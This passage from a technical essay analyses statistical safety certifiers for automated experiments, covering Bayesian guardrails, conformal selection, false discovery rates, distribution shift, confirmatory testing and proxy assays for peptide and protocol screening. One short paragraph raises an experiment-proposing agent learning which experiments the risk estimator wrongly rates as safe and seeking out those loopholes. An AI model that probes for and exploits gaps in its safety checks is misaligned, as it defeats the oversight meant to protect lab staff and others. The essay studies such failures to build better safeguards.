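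With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The theorem gives no guarantee here once α exceeds 1/1,024. When α was high, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options whose true risk was 50 per cent.

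Even a guardrail given the true rule had frequent explosions when it allowed a 10 per cent risk per choice, since 25 choices at that risk would cause at least one explosion 93 per cent of the time.

### When the posterior is only approximate

Nobody can list all theories of a reactor, let alone of the world, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the posterior with amortized inference. They cite work on causal structures and language models as a sign that this is feasible, but leave the effect of approximation errors as an open problem.

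Small errors in the network's posterior can change the guardrail's decision. Suppose the network gives the three reactor theories probabilities of 97, 2 and 1 per cent instead of 90, 8 and 2. The average risk falls from 7.6 to 3.1 per cent. The boiling theory falls just below the cutoff for α = 0.03, so the bound drops from 60 per cent to 1 per cent and the guardrail approves the run. A maximum over plausible theories is more cautious than an average when the posterior is exact, but more sensitive to wrongly excluding a theory.

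A known limit on the error would solve this. If the network never understates the true theory's posterior probability by more than a factor c, dividing α by c restores the guarantee, by the same argument as before. In the example c is 4, and α = 0.0075 brings back both dangerous theories and raises the bound to 95 per cent. But the theorem doesn't supply c, and the overconfident posteriors that Hermans and colleagues found suggest that c can be large. If the network assigns the true theory zero probability, no positive α will bring it back, just as no β can correct a standard deviation of zero.

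The guardrail also has to find the most pessimistic plausible theory for each proposed action. Bengio and colleagues think the set of plausible theories is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. Even a perfect sampler that draws 100 theories from the posterior has an 87 per cent chance of missing a theory with a probability of 0.14 per cent. Bengio's group suggests training the sampler to favour cautious theories, but the resulting bound is valid only if the sampler finds a theory at least as pessimistic as the truth.

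Records of harm can also distort the posterior. Suppose one theory predicts when cells die and another predicts when the assay records them as dead. While the assay works, both theories fit the data equally well, and a small enough α keeps both. If the assay starts to miss deaths, each wrong record counts as evidence against the theory about actual deaths. The bound can help prevent the first failure if the chemist counts tampering with the assay as harm, but the guarantee no longer applies after a failure.

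Finally, an agent that proposes experiments may learn which ones the network wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from finding such loopholes in the risk estimator. Tests on randomly chosen experiments would rarely reveal them, because the agent would look for the uncommon cases that such tests miss.

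## How many unsafe candidates slip through when millions are screened?

A certifier that rarely errs will still make many mistakes if it screens enough candidates, even when no agent is looking for loopholes. For example, a generator might propose a million unsafe peptides, each with a true margin of −1. The model's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, and its predicted standard deviation is correct. With β = 2, a peptide passes if its estimated margin is at least 2, which requires an error of at least +3. This happens with probability 0.00135, so about 1,350 of the million pass.

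This model's intervals have exactly the right coverage, and it rejects 99.87 per cent of the unsafe peptides. But if 1,000 of the peptides were replaced with safe ones that have a margin of +1, about 159 of the safe ones would pass, along with about 1,350 unsafe ones, so 89 per cent of all approvals would be false.

### Picking the most promising approvals

A laboratory that can test only 100 peptides would choose those with the highest lower bounds. If σ is right for every candidate, this lowers the unsafe share. The share falls to 58 per cent among peptides with an estimated margin of at least 3, although only about 54 peptides meet that threshold.

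The same choice backfires if σ is too small for a few candidates. If the errors for 1 per cent of the million unsafe peptides have a standard deviation of 2 but the model's σ is still 1, those 10,000 peptides produce a third of all approvals and about 98 of the top 100. The problem is hard to detect from the coverage of the 95 per cent intervals, which falls only to 94.7 per cent. Searching for novel designs makes candidates with too small a σ more common.

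Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) tested whether uncertainty estimates help with choosing candidates in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*. From 832 molecules with new scaffolds, they picked the 124 that seemed most likely to be in the top fifth for lipophilicity. Picking by the prediction alone was right 61.5 per cent of the time. First discarding the fifth of the molecules with the widest intervals lowered this to 59.1 per cent, and ranking by the conformal lower bound lowered it to 44.4 per cent.

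This test used a set of decision trees, and a neural network's intervals might rank molecules better. The test also fixed the number of picks, whereas a certifier can reject every molecule. Still, a laboratory shouldn't assume that the approved molecules with the highest lower bounds are the safest.

### When errors are correlated

Real errors are rarely independent. If every training reading came from the same faulty batch of cells, the model may overestimate all the peptides together. If this shared error makes up half of the error variance, the expected number of false approvals is still 1,350, but the median search has about 11, and roughly one search in 44 has more than 12,000.

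A laboratory that has screened one library without trouble may therefore have learned little about the next one. But a shared error is easier to discover, because if thousands of approvals are false for the same reason, testing a few will probably reveal it.

### What a bound on all candidates costs

A uniform bound, like SafeOpt's, covers all candidates at once, so if its assumptions hold there is probably no false approval among the million. The simplest way to get one is a union bound, which adds up the chances of error. For N candidates, the chance of any false approval is at most N times the chance for one, however the errors are correlated. Keeping the total below δ requires

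$$\beta = F^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\delta}{N}\right),$$

where F is again the standard normal distribution function. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| Candidates | β |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 |
| 1 million | 5.33 |
| 1 billion | 6.47 |
| 10³⁹ (all peptides of 30 amino acids) | 13.4 |

β grows slowly, but the cost in safe candidates is high. With σ = 1, a peptide with a true margin of 3 passes 84 per cent of the time at β = 2 and 1 per cent of the time at β = 5.33. In the reactor example, the certified radius around the first reading would shrink from 0.83 to 0.36.

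The calculation also assumes that the errors are Gaussian far into the tail, where nobody has data to check. Suppose they instead follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, which looks similar near the centre but has heavier tails. At β = 5.33, a million candidates right at the safety limit would then produce about 500 false approvals instead of the intended 0.05.

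SafeOpt's limit on the RKHS norm avoids this dependence on N because it restricts the whole function, but nobody knows how to justify such a limit for molecules.

### Limiting the false share instead

A laboratory may be willing to accept some false approvals if they make up a small enough share of the list. Statisticians call the expected share the false discovery rate (FDR):

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{false approvals}}{\max(1,\ \text{approvals})}\right].$$

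In Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, the method for controlling it is conformal selection, which works with any prediction model. In the version that usually finds the most good candidates, each new candidate x gets a score based on n calibration experiments with known outcomes:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{unsafe calibration experiments predicted at least as safe as } x\}}{n+1}.$$

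Multiplying this p-value by the number of candidates, m, gives an estimate of how many candidates are unsafe but look at least as safe as x. The method then chooses the lowest cutoff at which the estimated number of unsafe candidates above it is at most a fraction α of all candidates above it. This step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once.

The proof assumes that the calibration experiments and the candidates are exchangeable. An unsafe candidate is then unlikely to outrank nearly all the unsafe calibration experiments. The p-values aren't independent, because they share the same calibration data, but Jin and Candès prove that the procedure's guarantee holds under this kind of dependence.

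Their main example is a collection of 41,127 molecules screened for activity against HIV, of which about 3 per cent are active. They selected every molecule whose 90 per cent conformal prediction set contained only "active". Overall coverage was almost exactly the intended 90 per cent, yet about 80 per cent of the selected molecules were inactive. With 99 per cent sets, more than 35 per cent were still inactive. Conformal selection, with a target of 10 per cent false picks, chose about 26 of some 8,000 molecules. On average 9.6 per cent of its picks were inactive, but it found only 8 per cent of the active molecules. In separate simulations, a union bound with the same target found almost none of the good candidates.

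Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery*, applied the method to counter-screening, which is much closer to a safety test because it looks for compounds that are inactive against potentially harmful off-targets. On 15 industrial data sets with between 1,569 and 37,388 compounds, the share of wrong selections stayed at or below the set limits, which ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. An older method based on estimated prediction errors often exceeded its limit, especially on small data sets.

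### What a 10 per cent target allows

Conformal selection can't add information that the model lacks. For the million peptides, of which 1,000 are safe, keeping the false share to 10 per cent would require an estimated margin of about 4.3, and an average of only about 0.5 peptides would pass. The opposite problem arises when most candidates are safe. If 3 per cent of a million candidates are unsafe, approving the whole million meets the 10 per cent target but lets 30,000 unsafe candidates through.

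Larger pools also raise the minimum number of candidates the method can select. With 9,999 calibration experiments, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to an estimated 100 unsafe candidates in a million. At α = 0.1, the method must then select at least 1,000 candidates or none. At α = 0.001, a more suitable level for a safety rule, the minimum is 100,000. To certify a list of 50 peptides at α = 0.1, a chemist would need about 200,000 calibration experiments.

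The FDR is also an average over many hypothetical batches, so the false share in a single batch can be much higher. In one of Srivastava and Kassetty's tests, where calibration and test molecules were exchangeable and the target was 10 per cent, the method selected nothing in 12 of 18 runs. An empty selection counts as having no errors, so the false share averaged 13.9 per cent across all runs, which is statistically consistent with the target, but about 42 per cent in the six runs that selected anything. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual false share instead of its average.

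Bai and colleagues consider it unnecessarily strict to control the chance of even one false selection in drug screening, where a false selection mostly wastes money. If one false approval could injure someone, the stricter standard applies, and conformal selection doesn't meet it.

### When the new pool differs from the old one

The successful tests on drug data used random splits, which make the calibration and test molecules exchangeable by design. Srivastava and Kassetty compared this favourable case with a more realistic one, changing only the calibration data. With a 20 per cent target, the false share was 16.5 per cent when they calibrated on new scaffolds like those in the test, and 30.3 per cent when they calibrated on scaffolds from the training data. The model was more accurate on familiar scaffolds, so the method underestimated how often the model would overrate unfamiliar molecules.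 Fixing this took measurements on 428 molecules with new scaffolds.

*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) shows that a change in the share of bad candidates is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose 20 per cent of the calibration molecules are bad, because chemists mostly recorded successes, but 80 per cent of the new pool is bad. With a target of 10 per cent, nearly 40 per cent of the selected molecules can then be bad. Calibrating only against known bad molecules removes this problem, provided the model scores bad molecules the same way in both pools.

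Even a small difference between the unsafe candidates and the unsafe calibration experiments can make every selected candidate unsafe. Suppose there are 999 unsafe calibration experiments, α is 0.1, and 1 per cent of a million candidates are an unsafe type that the model ranks above all 999. The method could select exactly these 10,000 unsafe candidates. Choi constructs worst cases of this kind and finds that the contamination needed to cause them falls only in inverse proportion to the amount of calibration data.

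A later paper, *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023), adapts the method to pools that differ in known features, for example because chemists preferred to test certain structures. Giving calibration molecules different weights can destroy the helpful dependence between p-values, so the paper introduces a new selection procedure with its own proof. The weights are as hard to estimate here as for designs under feedback covariate shift.

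A more direct remedy is to draw a random sample from the new pool, test it and calibrate on the results. Choi shows that this keeps the guarantee even if the old data are unrepresentative. For a safety certifier, however, it means running some uncertified experiments.

### How many tests would confirm a low rate?

Suppose a laboratory tests n randomly chosen approvals and finds none unsafe. If the true unsafe share were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

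$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is the 95 per cent upper limit on p. Showing that fewer than 0.1 per cent of approvals are unsafe therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. At two experiments a day, this would take about four years. If one test fails, the laboratory needs about 4,700 in total. Even a proven limit of 0.1 per cent would allow up to 1,000 unsafe candidates among a million approvals.

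The tests must also be independent and come from the approvals that the laboratory will use. Three thousand peptides from 30 closely related families provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated ones. Testing random approvals provides little evidence about the top 100, as the example with the few overconfident estimates showed. Retraining the model also makes the old tests less relevant.

A certifier's developers might instead report the share of unsafe experiments it approves. In the opening example that share was only 0.135 per cent, even though 89 per cent of approvals were false. Confirming a share below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 experiments known to be unsafe. If 3 per cent of candidates are unsafe, finding 3,000 would require testing about 100,000.

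Exposing a bad certifier takes far fewer tests than confirming a good one. If 89 per cent of approvals are unsafe, a random sample of ten approvals will almost certainly include a failure. A small contained trial can therefore rule out a terrible certifier, but it can't establish that a good one is safe enough for a million candidates.

### Activity cliffs and proxy labels

Chemists use the term *activity cliff* for a pair of molecules with similar structures but very different properties. Cliffs are dangerous for a certifier because both a kernel and a network usually give similar molecules similar predictions. A peptide of 30 amino acids has 570 neighbours that differ by one amino acid and 157,035 that differ by two. If one safe reading leads the certifier to approve all of these, and 1 per cent of them are toxic, that reading produces about 1,600 false approvals.

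An uncertainty estimate can reflect cliffs that are already in the data. Srivastava and Kassetty measured how much lipophilicity varied among the ten training molecules most similar to each test molecule. Interval width correlated more strongly with this variation (rank correlation 0.31) than with the test molecule's novelty (0.18). The variation includes measurement noise as well as cliffs, and the two are hard to separate. An unmeasured cliff adds no variation to the training data, so the intervals near it can be narrow.

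The labels may also measure the wrong thing. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe a trade-off between assays that measure the property directly for a few dozen to a few thousand sequences and assays that measure a biased proxy for up to millions. For example, a laboratory can estimate how well an enzyme works from how many cells survive with it, but survival also depends on other things.

Laboratories that screen on a large scale tend to use proxies because only proxies supply enough data. If a toxicity assay uses kidney cells, a peptide that harms only liver cells will count as safe in the training data, the calibration data and all 3,000 confirmatory tests. No choice of β or α corrects for this, so the laboratory has to measure the real property on at least some of the approved candidates.

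### Protocols with many steps

A protocol can fail at any step. If each step of the twelve-step protocol only just meets the approval threshold at β = 2, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one step is unsafe is 24 per cent. Using a union bound over the steps, raising β to 2.9 would reduce that chance to at most 2.3 per cent.

If steps interact, the certifier has to assess the whole sequence, not just each step separately. For example, heating may be safe after a long wash has removed a solvent but unsafe after a short one. There are far fewer comparable past runs for a whole sequence than for any single step.

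Bai and colleagues warn that running conformal selection once per requirement, then combining the lists of approved candidates, may also fail to control the overall false share. Suppose two lists of 1,000 protocols meet different requirements, and each contains 100 false approvals. If only 200 protocols appear on both lists, all 200 could be unsafe. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that controls the false share for several conditions at once. It could cover limits on both temperature and pressure, but it would still need calibration protocols exchangeable with the new ones.

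None of the studies discussed so far tested a certifier on multi-step laboratory protocols. The nearest examples are simulated reactors with a few settings, and results for molecules and proteins don't show how well a model predicts interactions between steps. A proper test would need records of both failed and successful protocols, including the settings and outcome of every step.
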